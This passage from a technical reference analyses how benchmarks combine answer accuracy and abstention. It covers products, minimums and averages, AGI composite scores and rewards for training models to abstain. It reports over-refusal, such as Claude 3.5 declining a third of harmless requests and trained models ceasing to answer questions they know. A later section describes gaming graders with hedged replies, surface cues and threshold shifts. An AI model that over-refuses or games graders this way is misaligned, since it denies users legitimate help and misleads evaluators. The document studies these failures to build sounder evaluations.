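The results from *AgentAbstain* can be used to test how close the product comes. In the table, act accuracy stands in for *a*, and abstain accuracy is *b*. The last two columns are calculated from these accuracies, and the upper limit is the lower of the two.

| Model | Act | Abstain | Paired | Product | Lower limit |
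|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1 | 66.4 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4 | 61.1 | 52.5 | 53.4 | 48.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 49.7 | 52.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.6 | 69.8 | 49.6 | 52.1 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9 | 67.8 | 48.7 | 52.1 | 44.7 |
| GLM-5 | 82.5 | 61.8 | 47.8 | 51.0 | 44.3 |
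| GPT-OSS 120B | 78.3 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7 | 63.1 | 42.9 | 47.1 | 37.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 83.8 | 50.1 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.4 | 52.1 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 40.6 | 45.5 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0 | 42.8 | 36.9 | 37.2 | 29.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9 | 52.0 | 33.4 | 33.2 | 15.9 |
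| GPT-4o | 82.1 | 44.2 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 26.3 |

All 17 models score above 25%, the most a content-blind policy can reach. Most are much better at acting than at abstaining, with averages of 80.6% and 59.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 is the only exception, and it almost ties with Gemini 3.1 Pro on paired accuracy despite a very different profile. On the pairs where both models gave usable responses, Gemini alone succeeded on 35 and Opus alone on 36.

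The product approximates paired accuracy well. Paired accuracy is on average 1.8 points lower than the product, and the largest gap is 4.9 points, for GPT-5.1. That model's φ is −0.24, and the formula predicts a gap of 5.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 are the only models with a positive φ and the only ones that score above their products, by 0.3 points or less.

A slightly negative correlation is plausible for matched pairs because the two halves look so similar. If something in the shared material makes an agent cautious, it may decline both tasks, passing the twin and failing the feasible task. Otherwise, it may carry out both, with the opposite result. Either pattern lowers paired accuracy without lowering the sum of *a* and *b*.

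The published figures are averages over the eight categories. The two limits still hold, because they hold within every category and averaging preserves them. But the product of the averages can differ from the average of the products. For example, suppose one category has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, and another has the scores reversed. If successes are independent within each category, paired accuracy is 0.45 in both. But *a* and *b* both average 0.7, and the product of those averages is 0.49. Some of the shortfall in the table could therefore come from differences between categories. The published correlations can't show whether it does, because they pool pairs from all categories.

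The formula with *f* also holds after averaging, and it shows a difference that is not visible in the product. Gemini 3.1 Pro neither completed the feasible task nor properly declined its twin in about 4% of pairs, compared with about 17% for Kimi K2.5.

On this evidence, a designer who already has separate sets of answerable and unanswerable items would not change the scores much by switching from the product to paired accuracy. For 15 of the 17 models here, the product would have been slightly higher. The better reason to build pairs is that they control for content.

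MM-UPD, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images, scored pairs before *AgentAbstain* did. Its dual accuracy measure gives credit only if a model answers the original question correctly and also abstains on its unsolvable version. In the unsolvable version, the correct option is missing, the options don't fit the question, or the question doesn't fit the image.

Hasanov and colleagues report MM-UPD results for the same image model as before. In the part of the benchmark where the options don't fit the question, the unmodified model scored 78.8% on the original questions and 65.3% on the unsolvable versions. If these are shares of the same pairs, dual accuracy must be at least 44.1%, but the published figure is 37.2%. All 12 methods in the comparison fall below the lower limit on this part. Either the three columns cover different items, or the dual measure uses stricter marking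 than the two single ones. Either way, readers can't combine the columns as if they described the same pairs.

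## How much do results change when an average is replaced?

Replacing the average often changes the results very little. If one model is better than another at both answering and abstaining, the average, the product and the minimum all rank it higher. The order can change only when each model is better on one component, which is rare if the two scores tend to rise together.

Even when two models have similar averages, the product reverses their order only if the one with the higher average is quite unbalanced. If a model's average is *m* and its two scores are *m* + *d* and *m* − *d*, its product is *m*² − *d*² and its minimum is *m* − *d*. Suppose one model averages 0.60 and a rival scores 0.58 on both measures. The product ranks the rival first only if the first model's scores are more than about 0.31 apart, for example 0.76 and 0.44. The minimum ranks the rival first if they are more than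 0.04 apart.

### Do the two abilities rise together?

AbstentionBench shows that how much results change depends on the questions. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 16 and added four on maths and science. For three of those four, they copied solvable problems and deleted everything before the final question, so each unanswerable item has an answerable original. A language model judges whether a response abstains, and it was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample.

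In tests of 20 models, those that answered more accurately also abstained better on school maths problems with missing information. On FreshQA, where a question counts as unanswerable if its answer has changed since the model's training, higher accuracy went with worse abstention. Size made almost no difference to abstention. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar average abstention scores.

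Training in step-by-step reasoning can push accuracy and abstention in opposite directions. Kirichenko and colleagues followed up the 24% drop in abstention mentioned in the first section by stopping one of the two reasoning models, s1.1, after between 512 and 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Longer reasoning made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat on one maths dataset and got worse on another. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. Among agents, *AgentAbstain* found that acting and abstaining are largely independent.

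These results are from 2025. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research papers. Each question has five options, including "I abstain from answering". One version of each question includes the correct answer, and the other replaces it with a wrong one. Each model answered both versions three times.

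### One ranking under three rules

The values in the table below are this reference's own calculations from figures that Wilcox and colleagues published. The abstention score *b* is the abstention rate when the correct answer is missing. They don't report the answer accuracy *a*, but the two versions have the same number of questions, so *a* = (2 × overall accuracy) − *b*. This value is approximate because their overall accuracy is the median of three trials, while *b* is calculated from the pooled trials.

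| Model | *a* | *b* | Average (rank) | Product (rank) | Minimum (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.54 (1) | 0.25 (1) | 0.34 (3) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 (2) | 0.21 (2) | 0.45 (1) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 (3) | 0.19 (3) | 0.40 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.41 (4) | 0.16 (4) | 0.31 (4) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.33 (5) | 0.06 (5) | 0.10 (5) |
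| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.33 (6) | 0.05 (6) | 0.09 (6) |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.30 (7) | 0.01 (7) | 0.02 (7) |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.27 (8) | 0.01 (8) | 0.02 (8) |

Replacing the average with the product doesn't change the ranking, even though the two abilities don't rise together. In 24 of the 28 possible pairs of models, each model leads on one component. The models differ much more in *b* than in *a*, so abstention determines both rankings. The models with the lowest averages are also the most unbalanced, so the product widens the gaps. Astra's average is twice Terra's, but its product is about 30 times as large.

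Replacing the average with the minimum reorders the top three. Astra drops from first to third because it abstained on 63% of the questions that included the correct answer. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each move up one place.

None of the three rules captures how much a model's abstention rate rises when the correct answer is removed, which the paired design shows. The average rise was only five percentage points, so most of these models abstained at roughly the same rate whatever the options were. Only Astra and Fable 5.1 showed a statistically significant increase, of about 11 points each. Sonnet 5 comes fourth under every rule, although its abstention rate rose by just 2.5 points, from 48.5% to 51.0%, which could be chance. A limitation of all these figures is that language models wrote and validated the questions, and no Arctic scientist checked them.

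### The averaged AGI score

The choice of rule has much larger effects when a component is zero. The best-known example comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). *A Definition of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores a model from 0 to 100 in ten domains taken from human intelligence testing, such as reasoning, visual processing and working memory, and weights each at 10%.

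Fourati objects that this lets a system look general while failing completely in an essential domain. He recalculated the scores with stricter power means:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(The current version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues gives GPT-5 57%.) Fourati's measure is the average over exponents described earlier.

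GPT-5 falls from 58% to 16% almost entirely because it scores zero in one domain, long-term memory storage, which is the ability to learn and keep new information. It scores between 30 and 100 in the other nine domains, and their geometric mean is 59%. Fourati also plots a hypothetical successor that scores 30 for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55%.

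The 16% also depends heavily on the tiny constant that Fourati substitutes for each zero:

| Value that replaces the zero (scale of 0 to 100) | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.01 | 25% |
| 0.0001 | 16% |
| 0.000001 | 10% |
| No replacement | 0% |

Fourati's main formula uses scores from 0 to 100 and a constant of 0.000001, which would give GPT-5 a score of 10%. The published 16% fits only if the scores are first divided by 100, as they are in his appendix. He describes the constant as a minimal detectable level of competence, but no test of memory could distinguish 0.01 from 0.0001. The 16% therefore shows that GPT-5 fails completely somewhere, but gives little information about how good the model is otherwise. With the same constant, GPT-4's geometric mean is close to zero because the model has four zero scores. With a constant of 1, GPT-4's mean would be 9%.

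The result also depends on how finely the designers divide the abilities. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is a weighted average of five skills, including a zero for working out an unstated rule from feedback. Fourati calculates that the weighted geometric mean of the five would be 19%, and the unweighted one about 5%. He takes this as a sign that the domain scores are inflated. But any broad ability will contain some narrow skill that a model lacks, and using a geometric mean at every level would turn many such gaps into near-zero scores for the whole ability.

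### Seventeen benchmarks

Fourati's second example has no zeros. It uses 17 benchmark results that Google DeepMind published for four models in 2025. He reports his own measure only for Gemini 3 Pro (67%), so the means below are calculated from the scores he lists.

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 | 61.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
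| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 16.8 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 | 6.7 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score on 16 of the 17 benchmarks and comes first under every rule. The only change in the ranking is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 overtakes GPT-5.1 under the three stricter rules. Under the geometric mean, GPT-5.1 would stay ahead without ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, where Claude scored 36.2 and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5.

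The scores change far more than the ranking. GPT-5.1 scores 47 points lower with the harmonic mean than with the arithmetic mean, mostly because it scored 1.0 on MathArena Apex, a very hard maths contest. The choice of average therefore makes little difference to which model looks best, but it matters a lot when judging how close a model is to some goal.

Fourati argues that results on other tests support his stricter measure. GPT-5 scores 24% on it, close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4 scores 7%, close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning test.

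This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a test depends on how hard the test is. GPT-5.1 scored 94% on one maths contest in Fourati's table and 1% on another, so a benchmark could be found to match almost any composite score. The scores also don't match in his second example, where Gemini 3 Pro gets 67% on his measure and 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Comparing rankings would be a better test than comparing score levels. ARC-AGI-2 ranks the four models in the same order as the arithmetic mean, whereas Fourati's measure puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 above GPT-5.1. Four models are too few to settle the question, but their rankings don't support his claim.

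### Trading accuracy against hallucinations

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from autumn 2026, gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%. One more percentage point of accuracy therefore offsets a two-point rise in the hallucination rate. A model that answers everything has a non-hallucination rate of zero, so it needs an accuracy above 50% to score higher on these two components combined than a model that declines everything.

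Accuracy counted for less in version 4, when the two components had equal weights of 6.25%, according to VentureBeat. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, while Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking had 43% and 58%. With equal weights, Claude earned 5.3 index points from this benchmark and Gemini 4.1. With the new weights, the same results would earn them 6.4 and 6.0. Accuracy would need about 2.7 times the weight of non-hallucination for Gemini to tie. Multiplying the two components puts Claude clearly ahead, with 0.18 to Gemini's 0.06.

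It is harder to say how many right answers make up for a wrong one, because the hallucination rate covers only responses that were not correct, so a right answer affects both components. Suppose a model begins to attempt some questions that it used to decline. If its accuracy is *A* and its hallucination rate is *H*, it needs 1 / (2(1 − *A*) − *H*) additional right answers for each additional wrong one to keep the same index score. This holds for small changes:

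| Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Right answers needed per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 64% | 20% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 3.3 |
| 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | No number is enough |

The last row describes a real model, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists its accuracy as 79% and its net score as 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong. It declined or only partly answered the other 9%.

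Fable 5.2's index score falls even when a correct answer replaces a refusal. Its current results give it about 10.0 index points. If it correctly answered the 9% of questions it now refuses, its accuracy would rise to 88%, but every response that was not correct would then be a wrong answer. Its hallucination rate would therefore rise to 100%, and its score would fall to 8.8 points. This problem comes from how the hallucination rate is defined. Multiplying accuracy by the non-hallucination rate would make it worse, because the product would fall from 0.34 to zero.

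Some of the tests that Artificial Analysis averages use gates like those described earlier. In AutomationBench-AA, where agents carry out office tasks across several apps, a task scores zero if the agent breaks any of its guardrails, however many objectives the agent completed. In FrontierCode, a code change scores zero if it fails any check marked as blocking.

### Weights can matter more than the rule

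*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about weights from tests of 121 models on nine aspects of safety, security and privacy. High scores on some aspects tend to go with low scores on others. Claude 3.5 scored 99.3 for safety alignment but refused about a third of harmless requests. Across all models, the score for not refusing harmless requests correlated at −0.39 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

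The headline score is a plain average of the nine scores. Deniz and colleagues recalculated it with six sets of weights, each for a different kind of user. The healthcare weights, for example, emphasize hallucination and privacy. Among the top 15 models, switching from one set of weights to another changed the order of 27% of pairs on average, and GPT-4o's best and worst rankings were 13 places apart. When they tried 10,000 random sets of weights, models mostly stayed in the same broad tier, but the order within a tier was unstable.

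Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean has a much smaller effect on the same 15 models. In a calculation from the published scores, it reverses the order of only 4 of 105 pairs, all between models whose averages are within about 0.3 points of each other. GPT-5 stays first, and its score falls only from 81.8 to 81.3. None of the 15 models scores below 48 on any measure, so multiplying the scores penalizes them little. Using the minimum would change the ranking more, moving Gemma4-26B-A4B from fifth to first, because its lowest score is 70.1 and GPT-5's is 68.8.

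The mix of questions has a similar effect to explicit weights. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted the contents of 54 benchmarks by subject and compared 15 open models. It found that 29.5% of model pairs ranked in the opposite order on science questions and on questions about art and sports. A designer who replaces an average with a product without examining the mix of questions may therefore leave the larger problem unsolved.

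### The case for averages

An average is easy to interpret. On a benchmark with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable items, the average of *a* and *b* is the share of items that the model handled correctly. If the weights match the mix of questions that users ask, the average is also the chance that the model will respond correctly to the next question. A product of 0.25 has no such direct meaning for a single user, because users ask one question at a time.

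The arithmetic mean also reflects every gain. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose in seven of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues measured and fell in none. GPT-5 went from 0 to 70 in reasoning and from 40 to 100 in maths. The arithmetic mean more than doubled, but the harmonic mean was 0% for both models, so it showed none of this improvement. Fourati himself calls the harmonic mean "excessively punitive" for this reason.

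This advantage is less clear for answering and abstaining. A designer may want to give a model that never abstains no credit for additional right answers, and an average cannot do that. With ten domains, however, a model that has learned mathematics is more capable even if it still forgets everything it is told. Hendrycks and colleagues also report all ten domain scores beside the total, so readers can see the zero for memory storage.

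## Which forms of gaming remain?

A product or a minimum gives zero to any constant policy that scores zero on one component. Apart from luck, a content-blind policy can't exceed *A*/4 on the product or *A*/(1 + *A*) on the minimum. These results hold for any model, but they cover only policies that ignore the item, so they don't establish the broader claim that such scores "resist gaming". A model that uses the wrong features of the item can score far higher.

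### Recognising unanswerable items by their surface

A simple word count is sometimes enough to earn a high composite score. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) examined SQuAD 2.0, the reading test described earlier. Counting how many of a question's words appear in the passage separates answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. If a model with *A* = 0.8 used this count to decide when to answer, its product would be close to 0.8, four times what it would get by tossing a coin, even though it never checked whether the passage contains the answer. The same count scores only 0.573 when the unanswerable questions are ones that crowdworkers wrote for each passage.

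*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes a similar weakness in programs that predict whether a model will answer correctly. If the data include unanswerable questions, such a program can learn to recognize them and give them all the same label without using any information about what the model knows.

Surface features can inflate the answer score too. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. One cue is an opening negation, which *judging by the cover* found in 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones. The TruthfulQA team responded with a two-option version, described in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, in which the wrong answer resembles the right one in format and length where possible.

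The main countermeasure for unanswerable items is the minimally different pair, which *AgentAbstain* uses. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) does the same with linguistic puzzles, making each one unsolvable by deleting a single example. But the edit can reveal which items are unanswerable. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) made unanswerable items by deleting the correct option from ten-option maths questions, so a model could in principle identify these items by counting nine options. The models in the study probably didn't, since all of them still chose a wrong option at least 9.9% of the time. Wilcox and colleagues avoided the problem in their Arctic questions by replacing the correct option instead of deleting it.

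*ChainCheck* (2026) offers a more general check for programs that judge whether a set of passages is sufficient to answer a question. It adds a control edit that leaves the chain of evidence intact. A program that changes its judgment after this edit is responding to the editing rather than to missing evidence.

Fresh items built by a different process provide another test. Zhao and colleagues trained models to judge whether retrieved passages contain the evidence for an answer. They also trained a version without the step that balances the training data by adding or removing the key passages. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts, leaving out this step raised the average of *a* and *b* slightly, from 78.9% to 79.7%, when the test used a search tool that had also supplied training data. With a search tool that had not supplied training data, it lowered the average from 79.0%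 to 76.2%. Testing only on the original items would have favored the training method that generalized less well.

A designer can also score the reason a model gives for abstaining. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a small model with one reward for abstaining and another for correctly explaining what was wrong with the question. A model that abstains because of an odd phrase in the question is unlikely to earn the second reward.

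### Replies that pass as both answer and abstention

A reply can give an answer and also cast doubt on it. Asked about the dog of unstated weight, a model might say that it can't be sure without the weight but that the dose is probably 50 mg. If one grader checks for the correct answer and another for signs of abstention, replies like this can pass both. A model that worded every reply this way could have an answer score of *A* and an abstention score near 1, so the product of the two would be about *A*.

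AbstentionBench's grader instructions leave some room for this kind of gaming. Kirichenko and colleagues tell the grader to count expressions of "high uncertainty" as abstention. An answer counts as a non-abstention only if it comes "without sufficiently expressing caveats or uncertainty", and the grader has to decide how much is sufficient.

Such replies already occur without any attempt at gaming. In *MARO* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, one system responded to most unanswerable questions by noting that the evidence was missing and then giving a nearby figure. A figure from the wrong year can mislead a reader as much as a confident error, but a grader that recognises only answers and abstentions has to count each of these replies as one or the other.

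Published results may also contain double credit. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to abstain and tested them on AbstentionBench. On the Known Unknowns dataset, its version of Qwen3-8B abstained on 100% of the unanswerable questions and had an accuracy of 100%. Yet only 65.7% of its abstentions were on unanswerable questions, so it also declined some questions that it supposedly answered correctly. Either the graders counted some replies as both abstentions and correct answers, or the accuracy figure leaves out the questions that the model declined. Either way, multiplying the two 100% figures would give a perfect score to a model that abstained too often.

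The remedy is to give each reply exactly one label, either by counting any reply that commits to an answer as an answer or by reporting hedges as a third category. Zhao and colleagues make the model choose between two tags, one for answering from the evidence and one for declaring the evidence insufficient, so it can't collect the training reward for both. However, they still count a disclaimer followed by a guess as a successful abstention, which not every user would accept. For agents, *AgentAbstain* prevents this kind of gaming by checking the log of actions as well as the reply.

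### Moving the threshold

How often a model abstains is easier to change than how well it chooses when to abstain. The table adds the product and the chance-corrected sum to the earlier example of the unbalanced model (*A* = 0.8) that withholds one answer in five at random:

| | *a* | *b* | Minimum | Product | Chance-corrected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
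| Withholding 20% of answers | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The minimum rises by more than a third and the product by about a tenth, even though the model has become slightly worse at telling the two kinds of item apart. The minimum is easier to game this way than the product because it rewards equal scores however the model reaches them.

No study cited here found a developer doing this to a composite of *a* and *b*, so the risk is theoretical. But changing the prompt is enough to move a model along this trade-off. In the SimpleQA experiment by Pan and colleagues, the standard deviation of a model's F-score across the four prompts was on average 22% of its mean.

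Their countermeasure is the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The index is high if the model most often refuses the questions it is most likely to get wrong, whether it refuses 10% or 60% of all questions. To estimate it, a tester runs the benchmark normally, then asks the refused questions again with refusal forbidden to see how many the model gets right. The index varied by 9% across the four prompts, much less than the F-score did.

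Across eight test settings, the Refusal Index ranked models less consistently than the F-score. Agreement between rankings was 0.47 for the index and 0.90 for the F-score, where 1 means identical rankings. Most of the F-score's consistency comes from accuracy and refusal rates. After Pan and colleagues removed the effect of both, agreement was 0.49 for the index and 0.39 for the F-score, compared with 0.25 for random rankings. The index also requires questions that have correct answers, so it can't replace *b* on items that have none.

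A tester can instead run every model at several levels of caution and publish the resulting pairs of *a* and *b*. This also helps users who have good reason to want a more cautious model. Changing the threshold is gaming only if the developer presents the higher score as better judgment.

### Choosing what to report

A composite score can't prevent a developer from picking the most flattering components, items, prompt or formula. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, reports accuracy, attempted accuracy (the share of attempted answers that are correct) and an F-score for the same replies. It notes that guessing is the best strategy for accuracy, while attempted accuracy rewards hedging. Developers could therefore quote accuracy if their model guesses a lot, or attempted accuracy if it rarely answers, so the leaderboard has good reason to name accuracy as its main measure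 in advance.

The abstention score also depends on the prompt. Kim and Jung took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs and removed the correct option. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty for a wrong choice, Gemini 3.0 Flash still picked one of the remaining options 31.2% of the time. When the prompt told it to abstain if no option was valid, it picked one 9.1% of the time. Its abstention score on these questions could therefore be 0.69 or 0.91, depending on the prompt. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed the error rate of each of six models by at most 1.5 percentage points.

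Scores also depend on what the grader sees. In the *MARO* study, identical answers received different scores when only the record of the system's intermediate steps differed.

*TIAR* shows how much a summary can depend on what counts as a win. Its abstract reports the best abstention F1 scores in five of six categories. The main results cover two models, with one dataset per category. TIAR is first in one category and ties for first in another on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it is first in two and ties for first in one on Qwen3-8B. The total of five is correct only if ties count and a first place on either model is enough. The abstract also reports that TIAR beat the method it builds on in 17 of 31 datasets, but if the two were equally good, TIAR would win at least that many about 36% of the time.

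None of this shows that developers choose deliberately. Either way, the countermeasure is to fix the items, prompts, grading instructions and formula before testing, and to publish both component scores with the number of items used for each. Publishing the components also lets readers catch honest mistakes. For example, Zhao and colleagues list an average of 38.4% for a competing model, TrustAlign-7B, on QASPER, but its two component scores, 33.7% and 88.5%, average 61.1%.

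### Why products and minimums can be poor training signals

A developer can also train a model directly on the score. Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the group-based method from the first section. If every reply in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose four replies in training score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for correctness, but all score 0 for use of evidence. Their averages differ, so the model learns to be more correct. Their products and minimums are all zero, so with either of those the model learns nothing from them. If all four scored 0.1 for evidence instead, the products would run from 0.02 to 0.08. These differ only slightly, but GRPO rescales scores within each group, so the model could still learn from them. The minimums would all be 0.1, so improvements in correctness would have no effect.

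The same thing happens if training rewards a model only when it both answers the answerable question in a matched pair correctly and abstains on the unanswerable one. If the model answers 80% of the answerable questions correctly and abstains on 2% of the unanswerable ones, and the two are independent, only 1.6% of attempts earn the reward. About 88% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. Abstaining more often would greatly increase the model's reward, but training can reinforce only behavior that the model already produces some of the time.

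*SCOPE-RL* (2026), which rewards efficient reasoning, avoids zeros by limiting how much each kind of flaw can reduce the reward. Each kind of flaw multiplies the reward by 1 − λ*r*, where *r* is the share of reasoning steps with that flaw and λ is less than 1. This preserves some learning signal, but it also means a model can get some reward even if every step has the same kind of flaw.

When rewards are added, a model can raise its total by collecting the easy ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a reward that sums five terms, only one for correctness, and concludes that such a sum "describes a good agent without requiring one". In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), adding a brevity bonus to the reward led models to write much shorter replies and perform far worse, whereas multiplying the two avoided this.

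Direct comparisons slightly favor the product. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trained models that reason about images and found that a product of rewards beat a sum by 3.3 points on the MathVision test. *Self-Harmony* (2025) found similar final results on maths problems, though models trained with the product learned a little faster at first. Neither study trained models to abstain.

### A gated reward that did not help

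Zhang, Goel and Ahmad's *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) tested a reward that used a minimum. They scored each reasoning step on seven qualities, including logical validity and factual support. If the validity and support scores both reached 0.5, the step earned a weighted average of all seven scores. Otherwise, it earned the lower of those two scores.

A small model trained with this reward scored about the same as one trained with plain GRPO. On 100 HotpotQA questions, it got 19 right and the plain version got 18. Dropping any one of the seven qualities changed the result by at most one question (p = 1.0 in every case). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model trained with this reward scored 55.6% and the plain version scored 55.4%, a difference of one question in 500.

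This is weak evidence against non-compensatory training. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad used one training seed, and the HotpotQA runs lasted only 30 steps. They also added the gated score to a final-answer reward with three times its weight, so a model could still make up for poor reasoning with a correct answer.

A strict rule for choosing among finished answers was more successful. On HotpotQA, the default is the most common answer among the candidates. A language model acting as judge can overrule it only if the judge's choice appears word for word in the retrieved evidence and the default does not. If neither appears there, a separately produced "repair" that does appear can replace the default. The table shows the share of questions each method got right, with the p-value for its comparison with the strict rule in brackets.

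| Method of choosing | GSM8K (500 questions) | HotpotQA (300) | HotpotQA, new questions (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4% (0.003) | 15.3% (0.070) | 13.3% (0.125) |
| Most common answer | 55.8% (0.036) | 15.3% (0.031) | 20.0% (0.50) |
| Judge alone | 56.8% (0.14) | 15.7% (0.063) | 10.0% (0.063) |
| Strict rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

The strict rule came first in all three tests, but only three of its nine leads over other methods are significant at the 5% level, and none of those three is over the judge alone. On the larger HotpotQA test, it beat choosing the most common answer by six questions. The GSM8K result is weak evidence about non-compensatory rules, because on that test the method solves the problem again, checks the arithmetic and uses the new answer whenever it gets a usable one. The study also concerns reasoning quality, and none of its methods could abstain.

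### Training models to abstain

TIAR and GRACE (Zhao and colleagues) both train models to abstain, but neither uses the product or minimum of *a* and *b* as the reward.

TIAR starts with 1 for a correct reply, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It then adds 1 − 2*p* to the strength with which training reinforces abstention, where *p* is the share of attempted replies to the question that were correct. Abstaining therefore gets a bonus of 0.67 if one attempt in six is right, and a deduction of 0.67 if five in six are.

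After training on 656 questions, Llama still abstained too little. It declined 46.7% of questions with false premises and 63.8% of maths problems with missing information. Qwen sometimes abstained too much, as its results on Known Unknowns showed. The adjustment made little difference. Compared with the fixed rewards, it raised Llama's abstention score on two of the six main datasets, lowered it on two and left it unchanged on two.

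GRACE uses a gated reward. A reply in the right format earns 0.5 points, and correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient earns another 1. Only a model that correctly decides to answer can earn more, by quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer. A good answer therefore scores higher than a correct abstention. If answer quality adds 0.5 on average, answering gives a model the higher expected score unless it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the evidence is insufficient.

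| Model and test | *a* before | *a* after | *b* before | *b* after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8% | 74.3% | 42.2% | 74.9% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% | 91.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QASPER | 70.6% | 70.1% | 30.7% | 74.5% | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 44.6% | 0.24 | 0.40 |

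Three of the four abstention scores rose. On HotpotQA, however, Llama went from abstaining too much to abstaining too little, and now answers more than half of the questions it should decline. The product of its two scores still rose because its answer score more than tripled. *TIAR* and *GRACE* report single training runs, and Zhao and colleagues gave the untrained models three worked examples that the trained ones did not get. Small differences therefore mean little.

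A much worse failure is for a model to learn to abstain even on questions it knows. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied rewards that penalize errors and give zero for abstaining. Under such rewards, this failure can occur if answering everything loses points on average, because what the model learns from hard questions spreads to easy ones. As answers become rare, both the reward and the part of training that normally keeps a model close to its original behavior have less and less effect.

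Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way and tracked 500 questions that it got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. They think TIAR and TruthRL avoided this partly because their training questions may have been easy enough that answering did not lose points on average.

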